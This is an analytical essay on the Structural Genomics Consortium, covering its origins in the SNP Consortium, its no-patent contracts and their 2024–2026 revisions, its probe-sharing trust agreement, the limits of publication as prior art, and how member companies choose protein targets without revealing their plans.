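# The Structural Genomics Consortium and research without patents

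## Protein research, patents and how the consortium began

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) is a charity through which drug companies, governments and foundations jointly fund research on human proteins. Scientists in its university laboratories work out the shapes of proteins and make tools for studying them, and the SGC releases the results to anyone who wants them. Neither the charity nor its collaborators may patent what they find in their joint work. Under this rule, which the consortium's contracts set out in detail, a company that has paid millions into the SGC has no more right to its results than one that has paid nothing.

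### Proteins as drug targets

A protein is a large molecule that cells build from the instructions in a gene. The human body has more than 20,000 kinds. The SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* gives two examples: haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and insulin, which helps to regulate how the body stores glucose. Illness often results from a protein that doesn't function normally, and most medicines work by binding to a protein and changing its activity. A target is a protein that a drug might act on. Aspirin's target is cyclooxygenase, which produces signals that cause pain and swelling after an injury. Aspirin binds to it and stops it from working.

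A protein's three-dimensional structure is the arrangement of its atoms. The protein is often compared to a lock and the drug to a key. A chemist who has the structure can look for a hollow on the protein's surface, see how wide it is and which atoms line it, and design molecules that should fit. Without the structure, chemists mostly have to test large collections of molecules to see which ones bind. The SGC estimates that a structure, used well, can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more, but it does not explain how it reached that number. Sá and Tamtik (2011), in *Structural genomics and the organisation of open science*, were more reserved, noting that only a fraction of new drugs had come from the systematic use of structures.

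A new structure could also cost as much as a million dollars, by the SGC's figure, and by the late 1990s very few of the structures scientists solved each year were of human proteins. Sá and Tamtik trace the shortage partly to incentives. Solving a structure is slow, exacting work that tests no hypothesis, so an academic scientist had little reason to take it on alone. Supporters of structural genomics, the field that gave the consortium its name, proposed solving structures in bulk by working through whole families of proteins with fast, standardised methods. They hoped to cut the cost to around $100,000 per protein.

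Many steps separate a protein's structure from a medicine. According to the review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, researchers pick a target on genetic or biochemical evidence, confirm that changing its activity would have a therapeutic effect, search for molecules that bind to it, and then improve the best of these for strength, selectivity and behaviour in the body. Preclinical tests in cells and animals follow, then clinical trials in people. In the United States the start of trials is clearly marked, because a company must first submit an investigational new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration. The boundary between discovery and preclinical testing is less clear, and the two often overlap, according to *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*.

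The SGC works at the start of this sequence, on what the industry calls precompetitive research, which rivals agree to share because they compete on what they build from it. There is no clear scientific boundary for this research, so rivals have to agree on where sharing stops. A company may be willing to share the shape of a protein but not the molecule it hopes to sell.

### What a patent gives its owner

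A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the date of application and only in the country that grants it. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Because a patent only gives the right to exclude others, a company can hold a patent on a drug and still be unable to make it if a step in the manufacture infringes someone else's patent. Such a company lacks freedom to operate, which is the ability to use a result without infringing anyone's patent.

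Patents on finished medicines are fairly easy to justify. Trials are long and expensive, copying a pill is often cheap, and few companies would pay for the trials if a rival could sell the same molecule soon after approval. Patents on early results can cause problems because many later projects may need the same result. For example, one university might have a patent on a gene, another on the purified protein, and a small biotechnology firm on the test that shows whether a molecule binds to it. A company looking for drugs against that protein would need three licences before it could start, and any one owner could refuse or ask too much. In 1998, Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg called this an "anti-commons", in which knowledge goes underused because its many owners can block each other. It is harder to establish how often this happens. Sá and Tamtik discuss the idea and report growing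 worry among scientists and critics of patenting, but they do not count projects that stopped.

Duplication comes from trade secrecy rather than from patents, which at least require their owners to publish. When a company keeps a protein structure secret, its competitors cannot know that the work exists, so they pay to repeat it. If five companies each solve the same structure privately, the industry pays for the same work five times.

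Scientists in structural genomics argued about patents from the start. At a 2001 meeting in Airlie, Virginia, they agreed on principles for releasing data and recorded their concern about patents based only on a structure's coordinates, with no real use identified. The agreement still let laboratories delay releasing supporting data for up to six months, which gave them time to file a patent application, but the SGC would allow no such delay.

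### The SNP Consortium

The model for the SGC came from genetics. In April 1999 ten competing drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and Glaxo Wellcome, joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to map single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. A SNP is a place where one letter of DNA differs between people. SNPs occur about once in every thousand letters, and researchers use them to find genetic differences that raise the risk of a disease or change how a patient responds to a drug.

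The SNP Consortium (1999) told the US National Institutes of Health that each company had committed $3 million over two years and the Wellcome Trust $14 million, a total of $44 million, or roughly the £30 million that the SGC gives in its own history. According to Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, each company could either contribute a few million dollars alongside its competitors or spend tens of millions alone. The companies acted mainly out of self-interest. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application*, they hoped that research on the map would lead to discoveries they could patent, such as new drugs, and they wanted the map itself to be public so that smaller firms could not patent the same material and restrict research.

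To keep the map free of patents, the consortium planned to hold back each SNP until it knew its position on the genome, because publishing an unmapped SNP might have helped an outsider to patent it. In the meantime it would file provisional patent applications in batches to establish the date of each discovery. When a SNP was ready for release, the consortium would convert the application into a statutory invention registration, a type of American filing that put an invention on the public record and gave nobody the right to exclude others. Such a record counts as "prior art", earlier public knowledge that defeats a later claim to the same invention. In NHGRI's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), the partners repeated that they would not allow any patents to be granted.

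The consortium was to release its data to everyone at the same time, including the companies that paid, quarterly in the first year and monthly in the second. It had no laboratories of its own. It contracted with academic centres, such as the Sanger Centre in England and the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, set them quarterly production targets, and kept the right to end the work if a centre missed them.

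The SNP Consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and, by the SGC's account, found 1.8 million. Its form of organisation was not the only reason for this. By July 2000 it had found a little over 140,000. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole of human DNA, was by then producing sequence data far faster than the consortium had expected, and that month the two agreed to search for SNPs together.

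### From Cooke's proposal to a charity

In 1999 Rob Cooke of GlaxoWellcome asked counterparts in other drug companies whether a similar consortium for protein structures might be worth setting up. The SGC now says that the scientific and organisational success of the SNP Consortium inspired the idea. That is probably partly hindsight, because the SNP Consortium had only begun production that spring and had little more than a pilot study to show by July. Cooke could already see, however, that ten rival companies had joined the SNP Consortium.

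The Wellcome Trust joined the talks in 2000. Alan Williamson, a former Merck vice-president who had helped to form the SNP Consortium, joined to steer the talks and help write a business plan. *Wellcome discusses structural genomics effort with industry* (Butler, 2000), a report on the negotiations in *Nature*, gave the likely fee as about $1.5 million a year for each member. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust told Butler that the trust would take part only if the data were freely available, and that all the companies opposed claiming intellectual property rights over the data. If Morgan described their position correctly, the companies wanted the no-patent rule before the consortium existed, and the charity did not force it on them.

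By 2002 the plan had enough support for a preliminary agreement on the main points (heads of terms), and the backers began to look for a chief executive. They chose Aled Edwards, a protein scientist at the University of Toronto, who accepted once they had agreed to add a Canadian laboratory to the one planned in Oxford. Most of the companies had lost interest by then. In *The launch of the SGC*, Edwards (2013) recalled that only GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), formed when GlaxoWellcome merged with another company, committed money. He hinted that the reason was the state of the stock market in 2003 compared with 1999.

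The funding totaled about C$95 million over three years, and the goal was more than 350 human protein structures. The SGC's *UK-Canadian consortium commits $95-m to international health research project* (2003) lists the amount from each funder. The table converts the two British sums at the announcement's implied exchange rate.

| Funder | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | £18 million (about C$44.7 million) | 47% |
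| Genome Canada | C$15 million | 16% |
| Ontario Research and Development Challenge Fund | C$15 million | 16% |
| GlaxoSmithKline | £3 million (about C$7.5 million) | 8% |
| Ontario Innovation Trust | C$7.2 million | 8% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | C$6 million | 6% |

The SGC copied the SNP Consortium's rules, but drug companies had supplied 68 per cent of the older consortium's budget, and at the SGC's launch a single company, GSK, supplied 8 per cent. In 2003 it was unclear whether the industry as a whole was willing to pay for unpatented protein research. GSK's £1 million a year was close to the fee that Butler had reported, but the planners had hoped for several such fees. Charitable and public money covered the rest of the budget for what Edwards later called a project of "one person, no labs".

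Sources differ on whether the SGC began in 2003, when its legal body was formed, or in 2004, when its scientific work appears to have started. *Company Overview for STRUCTURAL GENOMICS CONSORTIUM (04714553)*, from Companies House, the British company register, dates the legal body to 27 March 2003. The Charity Commission's *STRUCTURAL GENOMICS CONSORTIUM* entry gives 29 May 2003 for its registration as a charity, and its legal objects include publishing the results of its research for the public benefit. The SGC had hoped to produce its first structures by the end of 2003, but Sá and Tamtik date the research sites in Toronto and Oxford to 2004. In the SGC's May release *Structural Genomics Consortium Celebrates First Anniversary with 50 New Protein Structures* (2005), Edwards spoke of the progress of "the past 10 months", which puts the start of the scientific work in about July 2004. RAND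 Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, which the SGC commissioned, and the SGC's *Structural Genomics Consortium reaches project milestone ahead of schedule* (2007) both give 2004 as the founding year. The consortium has since settled on 2003.

The SGC spent most of its first decade solving protein structures. In its second, it turned towards chemical probes, small molecules that act strongly and selectively on one protein and are used as research tools, not medicines. It now also generates data for training AI models to predict which molecules will bind to a protein. In June 2026, the SGC reported in *The Structural Genomics Consortium* that it had over 250 scientists and laboratories in six countries: Canada, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. (Its website that month listed Sweden instead of Australia.) It also reported having more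 than 4,000 protein structures in public databases and having developed more than 200 probes with partners in companies and universities.

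## The no-patent rule in the consortium's contracts

The SGC applies the no-patent rule through several documents. One policy covers the scientists in its university laboratories, and separate agreements cover outsiders who send proteins to the SGC or ask for its materials. These agreements vary in strictness, and the SGC has significantly revised some of them.

### What SGC scientists promise

The version of the SGC's *Open Science Policy* that the board reviewed in June 2020 applies to scientists who hold an SGC appointment, use an SGC affiliation or receive SGC funding. They may not file patent applications on their results, and they must follow the policy in all their research, including projects the SGC does not fund. KEI (2025), a non-profit group that works on intellectual property, quotes a 2024 version with the same ban.

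At the start of a project, the scientists and their collaborators must announce its general aims and expected results on the SGC's website. Once they have disclosed the results, they must promptly put the data in free public databases and make reasonable efforts to keep any materials available at a reasonable cost. The policy sets no deadline for disclosure, but the SGC promises on its website to release results "as rapidly as possible".

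A scientist who wants to join a project that conflicts with the policy, perhaps because a partner insists on patents, must ask the board or one of its committees in advance. They can approve the request, but if they refuse, the scientist must either turn down the project or leave the SGC and give up its funding. The policy contains no criteria for exceptions, so how strictly the rule is applied depends partly on the directors. Members may nominate directors, according to *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* by UIDP, a network of universities and companies.

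The wording for collaborators is a little looser. They must commit to making the joint results public without restriction, but SGC scientists are specifically required only to stop a collaborator from restricting *research* use. Read alone, that requirement might allow a patent that blocks only commercial use. The agreements for particular exchanges are clearer because they ban all patents on the results.

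Under those agreements, each side keeps what it brings to the work (background intellectual property), and nobody may patent what the work produces (foreground intellectual property). For example, a company that has patented a way of making a difficult protein can send the SGC a sample and keep its patent. The SGC may use the sample only for the agreed tests. If the tests show that a molecule binds to the protein, neither the company nor the SGC may patent that finding.

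### One protein under the June 2026 terms

The SGC's protein submission terms of 15 June 2026 show how the no-patent rule works in practice. They apply to outside researchers who send in purified proteins, which the SGC tests against large collections of small molecules. According to one version of its recruiting page, *Protein Contribution Network*, the SGC planned to screen 2,000 human proteins in five years.

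A researcher starts with a short intake form, giving contact details and the protein's name, sequence and code in UniProt, a public protein database. The form creates no obligations on either side. The SGC says in its *Protein Intake for DEL or ASMS Screening* that it will try to reply within seven days. If the protein looks suitable, the SGC invites the researcher to fill in a longer form about the protein's function, its links to disease, the molecules known to bind to it and how it is made. The researcher accepts the contract by clicking a box on this form, so lawyers call the contract a click-wrap agreement. The details on the longer form don't count as confidential, and the SGC will eventually publish them with the results. A company with an unpublished theory about the protein's role in a disease would therefore have a reason to leave that theory out.

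The researcher, whom the contract calls the provider, then ships the protein at their own expense. The SGC asks for 120 nanomoles, which is 3 milligrams of a protein weighing 25 kilodaltons, at more than 90 per cent purity. The SGC doesn't pay for the protein or charge for the screening. In its June 2026 backgrounder, the SGC (2026) offers contributors "validated hits" in return. A hit is a molecule that binds to the protein. The contract does not guarantee that the SGC will find any.

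After the screening, the SGC sends the provider the results in confidence, including the data on molecules that failed to bind. At the same time it may send copies to its partners, who must also keep them confidential. The contract doesn't define "partners", but in the opening summary the SGC describes them as others within the consortium. The partners consider whether to use the data in a benchmarking challenge, a contest for AI models that predict binding, and whether to work with the SGC on developing a hit.

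The results can stay confidential for up to nine months if nobody takes them further. If a challenge or a collaboration follows, they stay confidential for as long as the SGC decides that project requires. The SGC must then release the results within "a reasonable timeframe" under open access terms that it chooses. It names the provider unless the provider asks it not to. According to the current SGC's *Protein Contribution Network* page, the data go into AIRCHECK, the SGC's online database for machine learning, and the provider can use them like anyone else.

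### When someone files a patent anyway

The provider and the SGC each promise not to seek patents on the screening results, and to hold their employees, consultants and subcontractors to the same promise. Neither may transfer rights in the results to anyone who will not accept the same duty. A party could still break the promise, perhaps by accident. For example, a university's patent office might file an application without knowing that one of its professors had clicked the box to agree to it.

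The contract includes a backup licence, which gives the SGC permission in advance to use any patent that the provider obtains in breach of the agreement. The permission is free, worldwide and irrevocable, and the SGC can pass it on to others. If a provider did patent a hit, the SGC could license the patent to any laboratory or company that asked, and the owner could not stop them from using the molecule. The same licence covers copyright and other rights that arise without an application.

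The licence helps other people only if the SGC passes it on, and it doesn't apply to someone who finds the same molecule independently and never signed a contract with the consortium.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The SGC's terms of 29 October 2024 and its revision of 20 December 2024 are almost identical. In December the SGC added that it could not guarantee any hits and mentioned in the summary that the protein would have to pass a quality check on arrival. The larger changes came in the June 2026 version.

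| | October and December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the results before release | The provider, and SGC partners if the provider agreed | The provider and SGC partners |
| Delay if nobody takes the results further | 3 months, or up to 6 if the provider let partners look | Up to 9 months |
| Delay for a benchmarking challenge | Up to 12 months in total | As long as the challenge requires, with no fixed limit |
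| Delay for a collaboration | Up to 30 months in total | As long as the collaboration requires, with no fixed limit |
| Terms of release | CC-BY 4.0 (free reuse with credit) or similar | Open access terms that the SGC chooses |
| Backup licence | Each side licenses the other | Only the provider licenses the SGC |

In 2024 a provider who wanted quick release could refuse disclosure to the partners, and the results would become public after about three months. The June 2026 terms no longer seem to include that choice. One confidentiality clause still allows disclosure to partners only "to the extent the Provider has given SGC permission" on the form. It looks like a leftover from the older text, because the clause on partners no longer mentions permission, but a provider who objected to disclosure could cite it.

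The rules on reagents, the materials that scientists use in experiments, also changed. Under both the December 2024 and the 2026 terms, providers could choose whether the SGC might pass their protein to partners who would make antibodies that bind to it. The 2024 terms required the SGC to ensure that the public could obtain these antibodies for research. The 2026 terms let the partners make any kind of research reagent, own it along with any intellectual property in it, and sell it without restriction. This is hard to reconcile with the SGC's statement that all the reagents its scientists generate, including those they develop with partners, must be public without any restrictions on use. The SGC could answer that these reagents are the partners' own work and that no provider has to take part, but it still dropped a guarantee of public access that it had given eighteen months earlier.

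### The case against the confidential period

A critic could fairly say that research is not open while some companies can see it and the public cannot. The SNP Consortium planned no early access for the companies that funded it. The Airlie principles allowed a shorter delay than the SGC's nine months, but scientists could use it to file patents, which the SGC's terms forbid both the SGC and the provider to do.

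The SGC gives two reasons for the delay, and the benchmarking challenges are the more convincing one. Teams in a challenge predict which molecules will bind to a protein, and the organisers compare the predictions with laboratory results. If the results were already public, the teams could look up the answers. This justifies keeping the data from everyone for a while, but it doesn't explain why companies should see them in the meantime, especially companies that might want to enter. The SGC leaves the rules of each challenge to a separate agreement.

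The other reason for the confidential period is collaboration, since it gives the SGC's chemists or a company time to decide whether to turn a hit into a chemical probe. They could also decide after publication, so secrecy mainly helps whoever wants to start before everyone else. The no-patent rule makes a head start less valuable because nobody in the arrangement may patent the hit, but a company can still patent a better molecule that it develops later. Early access is also one of the reasons companies pay to belong. Partners have to keep the results confidential on terms consistent with the provider's own. Those terms allow use only for the purposes of the agreement, so a partner should not start a private drug project with the results during the delay, though it would be hard for the SGC to find out if one did.

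The objection is therefore correct about timing, though members can't keep the results to themselves permanently, because the SGC still has to publish them. The removal of the 30-month limit seems more serious than the ordinary nine-month delay, because a long collaboration could now keep data confidential for years, and only the SGC's discretion limits its length.

### Sharing probes through a trust

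The SGC uses a different agreement for the materials it sends out, such as chemical probes. Laboratories usually exchange samples under material transfer agreements, contracts that set out what the recipient may do with them. Edwards, Morgan and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A trust approach for sharing research reagents* that a university might sign thousands of these a year, and that delays averaged a few weeks but occasionally lasted months or years. They attributed most obstacles to sharing to worries about who would own future intellectual property.

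The SGC had already replaced negotiation with a standard click-wrap contract, which it had used for five years to send out thousands of reagents. The 2017 proposal, largely from the SGC and the University of Toronto's law faculty, was to make the recipient a trustee. In law, a trustee controls property but must use it for the benefit of other people. A scientist who accepts the SGC's Open Science Trust Agreement holds the probe for the benefit of the SGC and its members, other researchers, and members of the public whose health the work might improve.

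Under the current text of the SGC's agreement, trustees may not seek patents on the probe or its uses or use it in humans, but they may pass it on to anyone else who has accepted the agreement. If a trustee makes an invention that pertains to the probe while working with it, the trustee must give the SGC and its member organisations a free licence and may not enforce any rights against them. Companies outside the consortium get no such licence, so paying members are better protected from other users' patents, though they get no extra right to the probe itself.

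The SGC has relaxed the trustee's duty to publish. An SGC text that the University of Toronto still hosts required recipients to publish their results in open access journals and deposit the data within a year of publication. In the current version, the SGC only encourages them to publish. The SGC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page still lists publication among recipients' commitments, but its request page states that it is not an obligation. A company can now request a probe and use it in its own research without publishing the results.

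The agreement depends heavily on goodwill. Edwards and colleagues did not intend to sue trustees who broke it. They expected the research community to enforce it informally, and compared scientists to the ranchers of Shasta County, California. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson had found that these ranchers settled disputes over stray cattle by their own rules more than by the law. Scientists who broke the agreement might lose invitations to conferences or credit in papers. Informal enforcement is plausible for academics, whose careers depend on their reputations, but less so for a company that could get a valuable patent. The paper contains no figures on how often recipients comply.

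### What publication can and cannot block

The SGC's contracts bind only the people who accept them. The SGC relies on patent law against everyone else, because an invention must be new to be patented. If the SGC has published a molecule's structure and the fact that it binds to a protein, the publication is prior art, and an outsider's later application for a patent on the same molecule should fail.

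Publishing a result does not always prevent its inventor from patenting it. According to *Are patents compatible with Open Science*, some jurisdictions have grace periods in which inventors can still apply for a patent after disclosing their own work. In the United States this period is one year. Only the promise not to file therefore prevents an SGC scientist from publishing a result and patenting it some months later.

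Until publication, results that the SGC and its partners hold in confidence generally don't count as prior art, so an outsider who independently found the same molecule during the nine months could file first and might get the patent. The SGC's protein terms rule out the provisional applications that the SNP Consortium planned to use against this risk, so the longer the delay, the more time an outsider has to file.

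Patents on improvements are harder to block. A patentable invention must be new and must not be obvious to a specialist who knows the prior art. A published hit often binds its target weakly, and a chemist who changes part of the molecule may find that the new version binds a hundred times more strongly. If the SGC never published that version and specialists could not have predicted the gain, the chemist can probably patent it. In many countries an inventor can also patent a new medical use of a known molecule.

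### How HapMap dealt with improvements

The International HapMap Project used a licence to try to prevent what some called "parasitic patenting". The $130 million project began in 2002 to map haplotypes, groups of neighbouring DNA variants that people tend to inherit together. The researchers released genotypes, the variants that individual people carried. They worried that outsiders would combine these with their own data, patent the resulting haplotypes and then stop others from using the public data.

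Earlier genome projects had put their data in the public domain. HapMap instead borrowed from open source software, according to the abstract of *Resolving the Open Source Paradox in Biotechnology*. Anyone who wanted the genotypes had to accept a free click-wrap licence. In the 2003 text that KEI reproduces, users agreed not to patent any SNP or haplotype based on the data. They could patent a particular use only if the patent let others use the data for other purposes at no cost. They also agreed to share the genotypes only with people who had accepted the same licence.

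This restriction made the data harder to use. Large public databases accept only data without conditions, so they could not include the HapMap genotypes. Researchers could not publish individual genotypes in journals either, because readers had not accepted the licence.

In December 2004 the HapMap project dropped the licence, which the Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004) describes as a temporary tool. NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) explains that HapMap researchers had by then released data on about a million SNPs, the company Perlegen had released data on 1.6 million, and new methods made it easy to work out haplotypes from genotypes. The project concluded that haplotypes were now too obvious to patent. This was the project's own legal view, but the reasoning is sound, because once enough data are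 public and the next step is routine, publication can block patents on that step as well.

Small changes to a drug molecule can have large effects that chemists don't foresee, so publishing a hit seldom makes the better versions obvious. The SGC would need a restriction like HapMap's to stop patents on those versions, and it has chosen not to have one. The trust agreement does not cover derivatives, the new molecules that a trustee makes from a probe. Edwards and colleagues explain that they left derivatives out to avoid inhibiting later innovation.

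### What a company may still patent

A member can patent anything it invents outside SGC projects, even if it used the SGC's published results. A company might take a released protein structure, design a molecule to fit it, and patent the molecule and the medicine that follows. It might also start from a chemical probe and patent a derivative that behaves better in the body. A member may not patent the probe, the probe's uses, or anything from a joint project. Companies that pay nothing can also patent what they build on the SGC's results, and a rival may end up with the patent on the most useful improvement.

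The SGC also says that its patent-free results give companies freedom to operate. This is true of patents that the SGC and its collaborators might otherwise have held, but others may already own patents on the same protein or a similar molecule. In the protein terms, the SGC gives no warranty that its screening results are free of such claims. A company that wants to develop a drug from these results still has to search for other people's patents and, if it finds one, negotiate a licence or change the molecule.

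## How companies choose targets without revealing their plans

Under the no-patent rule everyone gets the same results, so a company that joins the SGC cares most about which proteins the scientists study. The SNP Consortium had largely avoided the problem of choosing targets by mapping variants across the whole genome, at a planned cost of about $150 each. No company had to say which variants it wanted. Protein structures cost too much for the SGC to cover every human protein. Its first budget came to about C$270,000 per promised structure, and the 350 or so proteins it promised were less than 2 per cent of the kinds in the human body.

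A drug company that asks for the structure of a particular protein is probably developing a drug against it or considering one. If the request were public, a rival could start a competing project, possibly years before a clinical trial would have revealed the plan. University scientists may also object, because they build their careers on their own questions and may see little point in working through a list of proteins that drug companies want.

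Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, used the SGC as a case study of how companies get around both problems. Their study was inductive, so they built an explanation from what they found at the consortium instead of testing a prior hypothesis. They call the SGC a boundary organisation, an intermediary between groups with different aims. In their account, the SGC lets companies disclose research problems with little competitive harm, which they call mediated revealing. It also lets one project serve several goals, so that academics have their own reasons to work on what companies want.

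### Hiding one request among many

In the simplest form of mediated revealing, the SGC acts as a trusted go-between. Each company tells the SGC which proteins it wants, and the SGC merges the requests into one list for its scientists to work from. A rival may later see that the SGC has solved a certain structure, but not which company asked for it.

Merging the lists conceals each company's choices better when more companies take part. If every member can see the merged list and only two companies have contributed, each can cross out its own proteins and know that the rest came from the other. With three companies, each remaining protein could have come from either of two rivals, and with nine, from any of eight. There can be fewer plausible candidates in practice, since a company known for diabetes drugs is the most likely source of a diabetes protein.

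By this reasoning, GSK could not hide its requests well in 2003, when it was the only drug company in the consortium. Anyone who saw a commercially interesting protein on the list could guess that GSK had asked for it, unless a charity or government might just as easily have done so. According to Donner's *A conversation with Aled Edwards*, the SGC had thirteen members by 2014, nine of them drug companies, which made a request much harder to trace.

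A long target list also helps hide each company's plans. Murdy (2008), in *International consortium encourages collaboration*, put the SGC's list at about 2,000 human proteins, plus 400 from human parasites such as those that cause malaria. That was nearly four times the 650 structures the SGC had promised for 2007 to 2011. A rival that obtained the whole list would have learned only that somebody was interested in each of those 2,000 human proteins, about a tenth of all human proteins.

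Companies still have to trust at least some of the SGC's staff, who have to know who asked for which targets. Members may also place their own scientists in SGC laboratories, where those scientists could learn what their colleagues are working on and for whom.

Anonymity is even harder to keep when a company works on a project jointly with the SGC. Under the open science policy, the scientists announce a project's general aims at the start, and the company's employees are likely to appear as authors when the results are published. Joint projects are now a large part of what the consortium offers. In its June 2026 backgrounder, the SGC invites new partners to collaborate with its scientists on their "priority projects" and reports that a quarter of its papers come from collaborations with industry. Perkmann and Schildt claim only that the SGC minimised the competitive consequences of disclosure,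 and even that may be optimistic for joint projects.

### From nomination to published result

For the funding phase from 2020 to 2025, the SGC listed four rights that a company received for its fee. It could nominate proteins for structural work, take part in joint chemical probe projects, propose people for the scientific committees and one person for the board, and send its own scientists to work in the laboratories. The list includes no limit on how many proteins a member may nominate and no information about who inside the SGC can see which member made a request. The founding partners' funding agreement, which is in a file that the Wellcome Collection kept closed until January 2025, may be more specific.

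The funders controlled the choice of proteins more tightly at the start. Edwards told Donner that the SGC had to solve its first 350 structures "from a list provided by the funders". It solved 465 by the 2007 deadline and 692 in the next phase, when its goal was 650.

The staff seem to have had a lot of freedom in choosing proteins from the list. In slides from 2010, the Structural Genomics Consortium advised other partnerships not to run projects "by committee" or by consensus, and Edwards told Donner that the SGC could choose projects without getting everyone to agree. Because the list was much longer than the number of structures the SGC had promised, a company could nominate a protein and never see its structure. Edwards also said that people lost their jobs if the SGC missed its objectives, which gave the staff a reason to prefer easy proteins. The goal for 2007 to 2011 at least included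 some membrane proteins, which sit in the cell's outer or inner membranes and are notoriously hard to crystallise.

In the funding phase that began in 2015, the SGC also took nominations from people outside the membership. These were for target enabling packages, sets of materials, tests and data meant to help other researchers start looking for drugs against a protein. A nominator chose one of four disease areas, such as cancer or inflammation, and uploaded a spreadsheet to the University of Oxford with a name and email address. The Structural Genomics Consortium ranked the proteins on four criteria:

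- how strong the evidence was that the protein's gene, or the amount of protein that cells make from it, is linked to a disease
- whether there was a plausible idea of how a drug against it would help
- whether researchers lacked tools for studying it
- how likely it was that others would collaborate on the work and use the results

According to *The SGC beyond structural genomics*, a network of outside experts helped assess the genetic links. Commercial value was not a criterion, though a company's interest would presumably make later use more likely.

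The privacy terms on the Structural Genomics Consortium's form, *Public Nomination of targets for SGC*, are a written example of mediated revealing. They allowed Oxford to publish the name of every nominated gene, its disease area, and whether the nominator came from industry, a charity or academia. Oxford promised not to share anything that could identify a person or company, and nominators could have their entries removed from its internal records at any time. This protection is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as a short membership list. If specialists know that only one company is working on a gene, the word "industry" beside it identifies the nominator.

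The form also separates the proteins on a list from the names of those who asked for them. Sá and Tamtik report that, under the Airlie principles, structural genomics centres published their target lists on their websites and in a public database called TargetDB. This helped laboratories avoid repeating each other's work and let outsiders compare a centre's results with its targets. A centre could publish its list without saying who had chosen each protein.

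When the public learns of a target therefore depends on how the target entered the SGC. Oxford could publish a nominated gene before anyone had worked on it. The SGC released each structure as soon as it had it, and Sá and Tamtik note that it strictly prohibited holding structures back for a paper or a patent. Results from the newer protein screening come out after the contract's confidential period ends.

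### Why academics work on a company's list

Perkmann and Schildt's other mechanism is serving multiple goals. Suppose a company nominates an enzyme because it hopes to design a drug against it, and the SGC solves the structure. The company gets the structure it wanted. The scientist who solved it gets a paper and can go on to study what the enzyme does in cells, perhaps with a university group that has worked on it for years. The company and the university group don't have to share each other's interests. In its 2010 slides, the SGC made it a rule that partnerships should produce publications for academics and deliverables that fit companies' internal interests.

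Edwards told Donner that balancing the funders' expectations was the hardest part of his job. Academics and public funders valued papers, while companies also wanted numerical targets to stop the mission from drifting. Edwards thought the SGC needed both companies and public funders. He said its scientists would tend to slow down and chase their most fascinating findings if companies weren't involved, and that many outside scientists would refuse to collaborate without public funders.

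The SGC was also launching a visiting scientist programme in 2008 for projects of mutual interest, according to Murdy. The SGC would pay for the experiments and give visitors full access to its equipment, and visitors would cover their own salaries and living costs. A university scientist with a question about one protein could use an expensive laboratory, and the SGC would gain an expert on that protein.

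A simpler explanation for why the SGC's own staff worked on the list is that it was their job. Edwards told Donner that the SGC hired scientists to do its work, whereas most consortia bring together professors who already have their own research objectives. Somebody who applies for a job at a structure laboratory has already accepted most of its agenda. The multiple goals probably matter more for the outside groups, who could easily have declined. There were more than 300 of these groups by 2014, so the arrangement attracted people the SGC didn't employ.

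Perkmann and Schildt cannot separate these explanations because they studied only one consortium. To show that anonymity made companies willing to take part, they would need to compare the SGC with a similar partnership in which companies named their targets openly, and perhaps one in which companies had no say in the choice. The SGC also differed from most partnerships in its patent rule, its numerical goals and a chief executive who had run it from the beginning. It was still running after a decade, and a consortium that collapsed for lack of members might also have used a confidential go-between. Their account of how the SGC works is plausible, but it doesn't show how much mediated revealing contributed or whether it would work elsewhere.

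### The board and the committees

The SGC's board governs the consortium, and its scientific committees direct the research. Edwards, the chief executive, oversees the organisation, and a chief scientist runs each laboratory.

In June 2026 the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Governance* page listed sixteen board members, fourteen of them under a company's name. Pfizer, Novo Nordisk, Amgen, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Nuvisan had two people each, and Bristol Myers Squibb and Chemspace had one each. The fee for 2020 to 2025 bought the right to propose only one board member, so some of the second names may be deputies. The chair was Guy Rouleau, a physician and scientist at McGill University who co-founded an institute for open science. The associate chair, Anke Müller-Fahrnow, spent thirty years in drug discovery, retired from Bayer and now consults for Nuvisan.

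Board seats seem to depend on funding. A 2024 list from the Structural Genomics Consortium included people from Merck KGaA, Boehringer Ingelheim, Takeda and Bayer, but none of these companies was on the board in June 2026.

In December 2025 the Charity Commission's *Trustees STRUCTURAL GENOMICS CONSORTIUM* entry listed only three trustees, the people legally responsible for controlling the charity. They were Müller-Fahrnow, Christopher Bi of Bristol Myers Squibb and Dafydd Owen of Pfizer. All three had made their careers in the drug industry.

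The board can approve exceptions to the open science policy, so people from companies can decide when an SGC scientist may join a project that involves patents. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because an exception that helped one company would usually hurt the others on the board, giving them good reason to refuse it. The trustees must also work within the charity's purposes, and turning the SGC into a private laboratory for its members would break charity law. However, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document STRUCTURAL GENOMICS CONSORTIUM* entry, those purposes cover research into the causes, prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness in general, so they don't determine which illnesses or proteins should come first.

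### Does industry steer public research?

Edwards told Donner that some academics had accused the early SGC of "doing industry's business with the public purse". The accusation has substance, because companies help choose the proteins and public money pays for much of the work. When Canada renewed its support in 2017, Ontario Genomics reported $16 million from the federal and Ontario governments and $17 million from drug companies. Sá and Tamtik saw a say in the research agenda as the main thing companies got for their money, since companies had no privileged access to the discoveries.

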